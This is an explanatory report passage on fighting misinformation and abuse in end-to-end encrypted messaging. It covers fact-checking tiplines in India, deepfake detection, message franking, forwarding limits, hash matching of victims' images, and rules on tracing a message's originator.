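The tipline was much better at catching popular images than popular texts, but it still did better on texts than the fact-checking websites. The websites' articles and linked tweets matched only 12 of the 119 most popular texts, or 10 percent, while the tipline's rate of 23 percent would amount to about 27. Kazemi and colleagues suspect that fact-checkers usually find their material on open networks such as Twitter and Facebook, and so overlook claims that circulate mainly on WhatsApp.

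About half of the images found in both the tipline and the monitored public groups appeared in the groups first. But among the tenth that people shared most in the groups, around 80 percent reached the tipline first. This is surprising, because a heavily shared image has more chances to turn up early in one of the 5,000 monitored groups. These images were probably already circulating in private chats, which the researchers couldn't see. Only a quarter of the tipline's 23,597 distinct images appeared in the monitored groups, which also suggests that many tips came from private chats.

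The second row of the table best shows how much a tipline could prevent. If every tip had produced an instant answer that stopped all further sharing, about 39 percent of the image posts would not have happened. That seems low if 80 percent of the most popular images reached the tipline first. Perhaps the 39 percent is a share of all images posted in the groups, including those nobody sent to the tipline, but the article doesn't make this clear.

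Many tips contained nothing to check. A journalist reviewed the 559 groups of similar texts that had at least five different wordings and judged that 257 of them, or 46 percent, made a checkable claim. Many of the others were advertisements or questions about an earlier tip. The most common claim was false advice that voters should demand a "challenge vote" if their names were missing from the electoral roll. People submitted it 2,121 times, in 213 wordings and five languages. Of the 257 checkable claims, 93 percent also appeared in the public groups. Because these were the tipline's most popular texts, the share of all tips that also appeared there is probably lower.

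These results come from a well-advertised tipline during an election and compare it with public political groups, which may not resemble family chats. The data don't include the fact-checkers' verdicts, so they show how well a tipline finds popular material but not how much of that material was false. Some of the researchers work for Meedan, a non-profit that makes the software Checkpoint used, although they say its research team chose its questions and methods independently.

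### Six tiplines in 2021

Two years later, Shahi and Hale, who had both worked on the Checkpoint study, studied tiplines run by the Ekta consortium, a group of six Indian fact-checking organisations. Four states and one union territory held elections that spring, during India's deadliest wave of COVID-19. The study covers 580 text tips that fact-checkers dealt with between March and May: 271 in English, 199 in Hindi and 110 in Telugu. More tips were about COVID-19 (215) than the elections (143).

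Fact-checkers took an average of 2.92 days to publish an answer, although the study's figures for each language imply about 2.6. English tips took 2.15 days and Telugu tips 3.2. About 94 percent of answers came within four days, which is quick for careful research, but rumours can spread faster. In 2019, half of the tips about a claim arrived within about five hours, on average, and 90 percent within 128 hours. If claims in 2021 spread at a similar pace, most people who would ask about a new claim had done so before the answer was ready. They eventually received it, but they might have forwarded the message in the meantime.

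Fact-checkers gave no verdict on the accuracy of 384 of the 580 tips, about two thirds. They marked these as inconclusive or out of scope, or asked for more information. One user asked what the capital of India was, and another wrote only that the matter was serious and that somebody should please talk to them. Of the other 196 tips, 105 were false, 33 partially false and 58 true.

Shahi and Hale infer that each tipline has its own audience because none of the 451 users had tips checked by more than one of the six organisations. The evidence for this is thin, since only 59 users had more than one tip in the data and the other 392 couldn't have shown any overlap. A user who asked a second tipline but got no fact-check from it wouldn't count as an overlap either. The tiplines did receive similar questions about vaccines, cures and lockdowns in different languages, so it would make sense for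 the organisations to share their answers, as Shahi and Hale recommend.

### A tipline for suspected deepfakes

India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit accepts only audio and video that users suspect is AI-made. ThePrint reported that it opened its WhatsApp tipline on 25 March 2024, shortly before voting began in the general election. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian coalition that includes fact-checkers, set it up with support from WhatsApp's owner, Meta, according to the company's *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024).

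*Year of elections*, by the unit's head, Pamposh Raina (2024), describes the procedure. A bot collects the file, in English, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu, and staff review it. If they suspect that any part is AI-made, they run the file through several detection tools, some free and others supplied by partners. If at least three tools indicate manipulation, the unit sends the file to outside forensic experts. It then publishes a report and sends it to the user. The unit determines only whether a file is synthetic. Its 12 partner media organisations check whether the file's claims are true, and the unit includes their fact-checks in its answers.

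Requiring three tools to agree makes false alarms rarer but fakes easier to miss. As an invented example, suppose that the unit used five tools with independent errors, and that each wrongly flagged 10 percent of genuine recordings. At least three would flag fewer than 1 percent of genuine recordings. If each tool caught 80 percent of fakes, at least three would flag 94 percent of them, but if background noise cut each tool's detection rate to 40 percent, at least three would flag only 32 percent. Real tools probably fail together more often than this example assumes. Raina says that detection tools sometimes struggle with AI speech mixed with noise or music, and Tech Policy Press, reviewing cases from 2025, calls audio manipulation both the most common kind and the hardest to judge.

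The unit has received fewer files than the publicity might suggest. By August 2024 it had received "hundreds" of unique audio and video files, while Checkpoint received tens of thousands of images and texts in four months. No newer total or average response time seems to be public. The unit is still operating, now as part of the Trusted Information Alliance. BOOM quotes Raina on a set of videos in which somebody had replaced the speech of Indian military officers with cloned voices. Some of the words were Urdu, which an Indian listener might notice even if the software's result was inconclusive.

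Recipients who forward a recording to a tipline can also give the company whose tool made it evidence that encryption would otherwise hide. After the unit reported several cases to ElevenLabs, the company banned a series of users who had made deceptive voices with its tools.

### Do the answers change what people believe?

No published experiment seems to have tested the answers that tiplines send to people who ask. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers sent people corrections they hadn't requested.

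The most thorough of these took place in South Africa, where the fact-checking organisation Africa Check sent participants three fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months. The researchers recruited adults through Facebook and randomly assigned them to receive short texts, one of three kinds of podcast, or nothing. Most of those who received fact-checks could also earn money by answering quizzes about them, while the rest got quizzes about popular culture. Of the 8,947 people eligible after the first survey, 4,543 completed the last one.

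At the end, participants given paid quizzes on the fact-checks were slightly better than the control group at telling true news stories from false ones that the fact-checks hadn't covered. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd if the control group's scores followed a bell curve. The quizzed participants' scepticism of well-known conspiracy theories rose by 0.11 standard deviations, or 0.12 points on a five-point scale. Those who received texts or a podcast with an empathetic tone shared less content from social media, by about 0.11 standard deviations.

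The effects were small given six months of messages, and they largely depended on the payments. People whose quizzes were about popular culture were much less attentive to the fact-checks and showed little improvement. The fact-checks also did not lead participants in general to verify more of what they saw. The effects did extend to stories that Africa Check had never mentioned, so a tipline that only answers individual questions might not produce the same benefit.

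Correcting a specific claim usually has a more visible effect on belief in that claim. In experiments in Brazil and India, corrections of COVID-19 misinformation reduced belief in it and willingness to share it by roughly 5 to 12 percent. The reductions were smaller in Britain, perhaps because few participants had believed the misinformation. In an experiment with Indian WhatsApp users, an unsourced objection from another group member lowered belief about as much as a correction that cited a fact-checker, according to BOOM. A tipline's answer may therefore be most valuable when the person who asked shares it in the chat where the message appeared. People are also more likely to pass on a correction from somebody close to them, according to research that Shahi and Hale cite.

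These results don't apply directly to tiplines. People who forward a message to a fact-checker already have doubts, so a verdict of "false" may change their beliefs less than it would change a believer's. But they also want to know the answer, whereas the researchers in South Africa had to offer people money to get their attention. A tipline could test this by randomly varying how quickly or in what form it answers, then asking users a week later what they believe and whether they shared the message with others.

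### Who pays for the answers

Fact-checking organisations have depended heavily on Meta, whose support has become less certain. About a third of the world's active fact-checking projects, nearly 160, were taking part in Meta's fact-checking programme in early 2025 (Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census*, 2025). In an industry survey, participating organisations reported receiving an average of about 45 percent of their 2024 revenue from Meta. In January 2025 Meta announced it would end the programme in the United States. Meedan, which provides technology to most of the Meta partners that run WhatsApp tiplines, warned that dismantling the programme would leave many of its partners in "an existential crisis" (Meedan's *Meta divests from information integrity*).

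Most fact-checking projects have survived so far, according to Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026), but many have less money. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 45.3 percent of organisations reported falling revenue and only 22.6 percent called themselves sustainable. Grants have replaced Meta as the largest source of income, at 46.2 percent on average, according to the network's summary in PressOne.PH's *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026). Grants often run out after a fixed period, which can make it hard to keep a tipline staffed every day.

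Meta still supports tiplines. In 2024 Poynter announced Meta-funded grants of $20,000 and $40,000 for six-month projects against AI-generated misinformation on WhatsApp. WhatsApp's *Report March 2026* (2026), which covers its commitments on disinformation in the EU, lists 13 fact-checking organisations that use its business products. They cover six of the EU's 27 countries, and three of them belong to the French news agency AFP. The report states that the number of partners in WhatsApp's formal programme has not fallen, but that WhatsApp plans no new measures in the next six months. WhatsApp doesn't give the number of claims that users submit, although the reporting form suggests including it, so outsiders can't tell how many people use these services.

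### Mistaken verdicts

When a classifier scans everyone's messages, most of its flags are wrong because harmful messages are rare. Tiplines avoid this problem because recipients have already picked out what looks suspicious. In the 2021 data, 138 of the 196 tips with a verdict, or 70 percent, were at least partially false. If 70 percent of the files a detector examined were harmful, and it caught 90 percent of those and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, about one flag in 2,100 would be wrong, compared with nearly all of them when it scans everyone's messages.

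Tiplines can give wrong answers, and none seems to have published its error rate. Some errors come from the matching software. A claim and its denial can share nearly all their words, so a user who asks whether a vaccine is safe could receive a fact-check of a different claim about the same vaccine. The mistake may go unnoticed because these automatic answers normally arrive without a person looking at the tip. A higher similarity threshold would prevent some of these mistakes but send more repeated claims to the queue for human review.

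People can also misjudge recordings, and the harm depends on which way they err. If the Deepfakes Analysis Unit called a genuine recording of a corrupt politician synthetic, the politician could cite its published report to dismiss the evidence. If it called a fraudster's cloned voice authentic, its credibility would make the fraud more convincing. The second error is more likely for noisy audio. Users may also misread a correct finding of "no AI" as confirmation that the claim in a recording is true.

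A tipline's mistake has limited consequences for the people in the chat. The tipline can't delete the message, close an account or call the police, and the user is free to ignore the answer. Because the unit publishes its reports, outsiders can also challenge them, which is impossible with a hidden list of forbidden images.

### Where the tips can end up

A tipline collects sensitive information even though every tip is voluntary. Its operator can see each user's phone number and what they asked about. Over time the operator could learn who worries about abortion law or a particular politician or disease. The researchers in both Indian studies received only anonymous identifiers, but the tiplines themselves need users' contact details to reply. A tip may also contain names or photographs of people who never agreed to share them, a risk that Kazemi and colleagues mention.

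One tip from 2021 came from somebody claiming to be from "AP CID", apparently the criminal investigation department of the Andhra Pradesh police. The sender asked the fact-checkers for details of a post about school holidays. The fact-checkers marked the request as inconclusive, and it isn't clear that the sender was a police officer. But the request shows how an investigator might come to see a tipline as a source of leads. A forwarded message doesn't reveal who first wrote it, so the tipline's records most directly expose the user who asked about it.

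Some services pass reports to the authorities by design. India's Department of Telecommunications (2026) disconnected about 3.95 million mobile connections based on 793,000 reports of suspected fraud from citizens through its Sanchar Saathi service. That is about five connections per report, so the department must have acted on many numbers that nobody had reported individually. This could stop a lot of fraud, and people who report a fraudster presumably want the authorities to act. But the reports have much heavier consequences than a fact-check, and the department's statement gives no figure for wrongful disconnections.

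The Indian government also runs its own fact-checking service, which judges claims about that same government. Between April 2020 and February 2026 it received 257,825 queries, according to the Press Information Bureau, and treated 184,260 of them (71 percent) as irrelevant because they didn't concern the national government. The National e-Governance Division notes that in September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a rule on a government fact-check unit as unconstitutional. The rule would have pressured online platforms to remove content about the government that the unit had labelled false.

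An independent tipline can reduce these risks by deleting phone numbers once it has answered and by publishing how it handles police requests. A court could still demand any records the tipline holds.

Tips can also supply lists for other safeguards. Kazemi and colleagues suggest hashing popular misleading images so that a phone could warn its user when one arrives. They estimate that this could identify up to 40 percent of the shares of potential misinformation in public groups, if fact-checkers chose the right items and worked quickly. In their design, users would choose whose list to install and what the phone does after a match, much as they choose antivirus software. An app that made the list compulsory or reported matches would raise all the objections to client-side scanning.

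### Messages that nobody forwards

People's failure to report messages limits tiplines much more than deliberate evasion does. Fewer than 20 percent of Indian users verify news before they share it, according to a study by the Indian School of Business with more than 5,500 respondents. Presumably far fewer send it to a fact-checker.

However, a tipline doesn't need everyone to ask. If each recipient independently has a small chance q of forwarding a message to the tipline, and n people receive it, the chance that at least one of them forwards it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a thousand, a message that reaches 10,000 people is almost certain to produce a tip. The chance is about 3 percent for a class chat with 30 members and 0.1 percent for a single recipient. This is probably the main reason the 2019 tipline caught two thirds of the most popular images. It also means tiplines are least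 likely to detect the harms that involve the fewest people.

Recipients differ in how likely they are to ask about a message, so wide circulation doesn't guarantee a tip. A flattering story about a group's favourite politician may reach thousands of people who don't want to doubt it. Tips also depend on language. PROTO advertised its tipline mainly in Hindi and English, and those languages accounted for 82 percent of the texts with checkable claims.

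Tiplines work best against deceptions that many people receive and don't want to fall for, such as a fake video of a business leader recommending an investment. The recipient has a reason to ask, a file to forward and often a few days to decide. Once someone has checked the video, every later recipient who asks can get an answer immediately. A cloned voice that asks a grandmother for money is a harder case. She doesn't want to be deceived either, but she may have only minutes to decide, and an unrecorded call leaves her nothing to forward.

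When both sender and recipient want the material, neither has a reason to send it to a fact-checker. This is true of two people who exchange CSAM, and of a pupil who enjoys a cruel picture of a classmate. The girls in Almendralejo certainly didn't want the pictures, but they already knew that the pictures were fake. A fact-checker's confirmation might have helped them convince other people, but it wouldn't have removed any copies from people's phones. A recipient who wanted somebody to act against the sender would have had to go to the police, a hotline with legal authority to handle such pictures, or the messaging service.

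## What can the messaging service do without reading messages?

A messaging service can verify what a recipient reports, slow the spread of messages that many people forward, and act against accounts and groups that look abusive based on information other than message content. It can do all of this while reading only the messages that a participant chooses to show it. These measures work best when a recipient objects to a message or when the abuse involves many chats, but they do little about a picture that two people exchange willingly.

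### How a service can verify a report

When somebody reports an account on WhatsApp, the app sends the company the last five messages from that conversation. Messenger sends 30, and Signal's reports contain no message content, according to *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I've Sent?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

Moderators on a public network can look up a reported post to see whether it is real. An encrypted service has relayed only scrambled data, so a spiteful user could invent an incriminating message and report it. Facebook introduced message franking, a cryptographic method that lets a recipient prove to the service what a sender sent, to prevent this. Rahalkar and Virgaonkar, in their survey *Content Moderation Schemes in End-to-End Encrypted Systems*, describe how it works:

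1. The sender's phone picks a fresh random key and uses it to compute a short code from the message. This code is called a commitment. It reveals nothing about the message, but nobody can feasibly find a different message that fits it.
2. The phone encrypts the message together with the key, and sends the result to the service along with the commitment.
3. The service can't read the message, but it can see the commitment. It uses a secret of its own to compute a tag that ties the commitment to the sender, and passes everything on.
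4. The recipient's phone decrypts the message and the key, and checks that they produce the commitment. If they don't, it rejects the message.
5. To report the message, the recipient sends the service the message, the key, the commitment and the tag.
6. The service checks that the tag is its own, and that the message and key produce the commitment.

The recipient can't report an invented message, because the service never tagged a commitment to it. If the sender attaches a false commitment to escape reports, the recipient's phone rejects the message. The service doesn't need to store messages and learns nothing about unreported ones. Only the service can check its tags, so a recipient who leaks a chat can't use them to prove publicly that it is genuine.

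A flaw in Facebook's first version let a sender send a picture or video that the recipient could not successfully report. Researchers have since designed versions with much stronger security proofs. They have also adapted the method for services such as Signal that try not to learn who sent a message.

A verified report shows which account sent a file, but not whether AI made the file or who was using the account. Franking would not have helped the owners of the hijacked accounts in North Rhine-Westphalia, because their accounts had sent the material.

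### When a genuine message misleads

Suppose Alice sends Bob a joke and then writes that her dog has died. Bob replies, "Hilarious." If Alice reports only her second message and Bob's reply, Bob looks cruel, even though both messages are genuine. He may have been answering the joke before he received the news about the dog. Timestamps wouldn't show whether he was, because they record when messages passed through the server, not what Bob had received when he replied.

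In *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, Namavari and Ristenpart (2025) solve this by having the service keep two counters for each person in a chat, one for messages sent and one for messages received. Whenever a phone sends or receives a message, the service issues a tag that includes that person's current counts.

In the example, the tag on Bob's reply would show that he had received only one message when he sent it, so he hadn't seen the news. The tag on Alice's message about the dog would show that it was the second she had sent. Moderators would know that her report left one out, and could ask for it.

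The method also lets people report messages they sent, which earlier versions of franking did not allow. The service can accept these messages because the recipient's phone has confirmed receiving them. A reporter can also keep a message's content hidden by withholding its key, while still proving that the message existed and where it came in the conversation.

The proofs assume that the service records the order of events honestly. A modified app could refuse to confirm receiving a message, which would prevent the sender from including that message in a report. The sender's app would detect the refusal and could end the conversation, but it could not prove the misbehaviour to a moderator. Large services may find it inconvenient to keep counters for every chat. Namavari and Ristenpart offer a variant that stores the counters on users' phones.

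### Why people hesitate to report

Verification is useful only if people report abuse. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 47 percent of people who had experienced harassment did not report it. To find out how privacy affects this decision, they interviewed 16 users of encrypted apps for an average of 68 minutes each. Participants arranged cards on a digital board to show who they thought would see a report and what it would contain. They then decided what they would do in invented cases of harassment where the conversation also exposed something personal, such as a photo or their political views.

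Most participants worried about revealing the conversation itself, rather than account or device details, which they assumed the company already had. Many wanted to share just enough to show that the other person was at fault, and some would share more if the report were anonymous. Participants generally trusted a company's moderators more than volunteers in their own community, who might know them personally.

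Participants were more inclined to report abuse in a group than in a private chat. One woman said she could delete an abusive photo of herself from a private chat, but in a group other people would still see it, so she would risk showing it to moderators. Several doubted that reporting would help once the abuser had a copy of a photo or knew their address. Another participant feared that police might take a stalking victim less seriously if she had never reported the stalker's messages.

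The study can't show how common these concerns are. The researchers recruited partly through online privacy forums, and although 11 of the participants had reported something before, most had experienced only spam. Still, the reasoning probably applies especially to faked nudes, because a girl who reports one has to show it to strangers who may not know it is fake.

Wang and colleagues suggest letting people choose which messages to include in a report and letting them obscure an intimate photo while still proving that it exists. Transcript franking would allow part of this, since a reporter could withhold the photo's contents and reveal the threats around it. But moderators couldn't judge the photo unless she later supplied the key.

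### Reports made in bad faith

Giving reporters more choice also makes it easier to mislead moderators. A reporter could, for example, leave out the context that makes it obvious a message is a joke. Transcript franking would reveal the gap, but a moderator would still have to ask what was missing. Wang and colleagues propose letting the accused person supply evidence too, though they warn that an abuser who learns of a report may retaliate.

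Franking does not stop groups from silencing someone by reporting genuine, lawful messages in large numbers. If a service automatically suspends accounts after a certain number of reports, 50 people who dislike an activist can get the activist's account suspended without faking any messages. Human review can prevent this, but it costs money. There seem to be no published figures for how often encrypted services act on false reports.

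### Do forwarding limits hit the right messages?

WhatsApp's forwarding limits don't depend on reports. A user can forward an ordinary message to up to five chats at a time. Once the hidden counter reaches five and the "forwarded many times" label appears, the user can forward it to only one chat at a time. The app enforces the limit on the phone, so WhatsApp doesn't have to know what the message contains.

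Suppose that one member of every chat that receives a message forwards it to five new chats. The fifth round of forwarding reaches 3,125 chats. The sixth would reach another 15,625 without the stricter limit, but only another 3,125 with it. The limit slows people down but doesn't stop them, because anyone can forward the message again to another chat.

This safeguard is well targeted only if harmful messages spread differently from harmless ones. For the donated groups in Uttar Pradesh, Liu and colleagues estimated how many further groups each group passed a message to, on average, and how many steps the message travelled. The table's last column is calculated from their averages and assumes that a message spreads as a perfectly regular tree.

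| Type of message | Further groups per group | Steps | Groups reached in such a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 3.82 | 4.92 | About 990 |
| Hate speech | 3.78 | 4.89 | About 910 |
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 | About 770 |
| Harmless, forwarded many times | 3.47 | 4.77 | About 530 |
| Unlabelled, mostly less forwarded | 2.85 | 4.50 | About 170 |

Small differences in the averages therefore become large differences in reach. Allowing for the size of the groups, Liu and colleagues estimated that harmful messages reached about five times as many people as normal ones. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the fact-checker looked for harm only among messages that people had already forwarded many times. Harmful messages reached nearly twice as many people as harmless messages that were just as heavily forwarded.

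The pattern holds on average, but it is a poor way to judge any single message. The figures vary widely within each category. If they followed bell curves, a random piece of misinformation would spread to more groups per step than a random harmless viral message only about 60 percent of the time. Limiting video wouldn't target harmful messages much more precisely. About 87 percent of the hate speech and propaganda was video, but the format explained little of the extra spread once the researchers accounted for content.

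The limit therefore slows many innocent messages. At most 31 percent of the heavily forwarded items that the fact-checker reviewed were harmful, so the counter would be too imprecise to justify closing accounts. It seems acceptable for delaying messages, because only about 1.4 percent of all messages in the donated groups had been forwarded often enough to trigger the stricter limit, and somebody whose festival greeting triggers it can still send the greeting.

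Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the limits work. Their data come from 2023 and 2024, years after WhatsApp introduced the stricter limit, so the table shows what still spreads under that limit.

### Judging accounts and groups from the outside

The service can also look for accounts that behave suspiciously. An account opened this morning that has already written to 300 strangers is probably sending spam or attempting fraud, whether a person or a language model wrote the messages. Kamara and colleagues concluded that analysing metadata like this and encouraging user reports were the two technical approaches most likely to preserve the guarantees of encryption. They thought both approaches could detect a significant amount of spam, misinformation and child sexual abuse material, but called for more research to measure how well the approaches work.

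Behaviour can also mislead. A volunteer organising help after a flood may open a new account and write to hundreds of strangers, just as a scammer might. A fraudster who clones one voice and makes one call looks like any other caller. Metadata is sensitive too, because a record of who contacted a journalist the night before a leak could expose a source even if nobody read the messages.

WhatsApp can also see a group's name, description and picture, whereas Signal encrypts these. In November 2026 Ofcom revised its guidance on how services should recognise illegal content. Martin reports that, for encrypted chats, it now allows a service to judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description, or coded terms backed by a British police report. According to Ofcom's *Illegal content judgements guidance*, the law requires a service to treat content as illegal when it has "reasonable grounds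 to infer" that it is, even if the service isn't certain.

A messaging service can act against a group that openly advertises CSAM, even though it can't see what the members exchange. Encryption alone seems a poor reason to leave such a group open. But closing a group affects everyone in it, including people who were added by somebody else and never opened the chat. Suppose a service assessed ten million groups and wrongly closed one in 100,000. If each group had 100 members, the mistakes would affect 10,000 people. Ofcom acknowledged that this kind of enforcement "may interfere significantly with users' privacy".

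The accompanying rules would require services to permanently ban adults whom they discover sharing CSAM or grooming children. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Ofcom allows exceptions for victims and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted images, because someone might send CSAM to get the recipient into trouble. The reporting exception is sensible, but it may not protect someone who was asleep or had muted the group.

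The method could also easily be used against protesters, because a government could supply their coded terms as readily as those of abusers, and the service would need no new technology to act on them. In Britain, requiring a police report limits this, provided the police are independent and an outsider can check the reports. People who want to hide a group's purpose can easily evade the method, so it mostly catches groups that advertise their purpose.

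### Fingerprints that victims supply

Some victims can start the search for a picture themselves. StopNCII, a free service for adults run by the British charity SWGfL, computes a perceptual hash of an intimate picture on the victim's own device. The picture never leaves the device. Participating companies receive the hash and compare it with uploads to their services. Report Remove, from the Internet Watch Foundation and the helpline Childline, serves under-18s in Britain. The child submits the picture itself, and an analyst assesses it before the foundation shares a hash.

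This overcomes one drawback of using lists against AI-made images, because the victim doesn't have to wait for an organisation to find the picture. If she has a copy of a faked nude, its hash can reach companies before the picture spreads to their sites. But she needs a copy, and she may be the last person to see the picture. A second fake of her, generated from a different photograph, would have a different hash.

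British regulation now supports this approach. *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) sets out Ofcom's May 2026 decision to recommend that certain services use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place.

This kind of matching works on social networks, pornographic sites and other services that can read uploads. It doesn't work in encrypted chats, where the company has the hash of the victim's picture but no readable picture to compare it with. In Almendralejo, it couldn't have removed the pictures from the two WhatsApp groups, but it might have blocked copies on participating pornographic sites.

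The app would have to check pictures on the phone before encrypting them to use the hashes inside a chat. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026) wants the law to require encrypted services to do this for CSAM, and calls such checks privacy-preserving. Using the hashes this way would turn a service that victims choose to use into a check on everybody's pictures, with the risks that critics of client-side scanning describe.

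People can also submit hashes of pictures that aren't intimate. StopNCII never sees the pictures, so it can't tell whether a hash comes from an intimate photo or from a news photograph that a politician would like to suppress. A company that can read uploads can check a matched image before removing it, but an encrypted app that blocked matches automatically would have no such safeguard. Report Remove avoids most of this problem because an analyst sees the picture, though some children may find that hard to accept.

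### Tracing the first sender

A verified report identifies the account that sent a message to the person who reported it. That account may only have forwarded the message, so governments have asked services to trace messages to their original sender. Rules that India issued in 2021 require messaging services with more than five million registered users there to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message if a court or an authorised official orders it. The rules allow such orders only for serious matters, such as public order, rape and CSAM, and only when less intrusive means wouldn't work. If the message came from abroad, the first person to send it within India counts as its originator.

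The government had a serious reason to want this. Liu and colleagues recount that false rumours on WhatsApp about child kidnappers led to the deaths of more than two dozen innocent people in India. Forwarding limits may slow such a rumour, but they don't help the police find whoever started it.

Nobody knows in advance which message the police will ask about. When WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in 2021, it argued that it would therefore have to keep a fingerprint of every message anyone sends. The rules say a service need not reveal the contents of messages, but that gives limited protection, because an official who already has a copy of a cartoon, for example, needs only the name of the person who first shared it.

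Tracing can also identify the wrong person. Liu and colleagues point out that the same content can enter WhatsApp by two independent routes, so it may have no single origin. Someone who saves an AI-made video from a public website and sends it to a cousin could become its first originator in India, even if the person who made it never used WhatsApp. Cryptography can prove that the cousin received the video from that account, but not that the sender made the video, believed it or meant any harm.

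Tracing is more likely than a messaging service's other options to be extended beyond its original purpose. It requires records about everybody's messages before anyone has complained, and extending it to another offence would take only a change in the rules. Forwarding limits, by contrast, need only a counter, and franking reveals a message only when a participant reports it. People who plan ahead can easily avoid tracing, so it would mostly expose those who shared something without expecting the police to take an interest.
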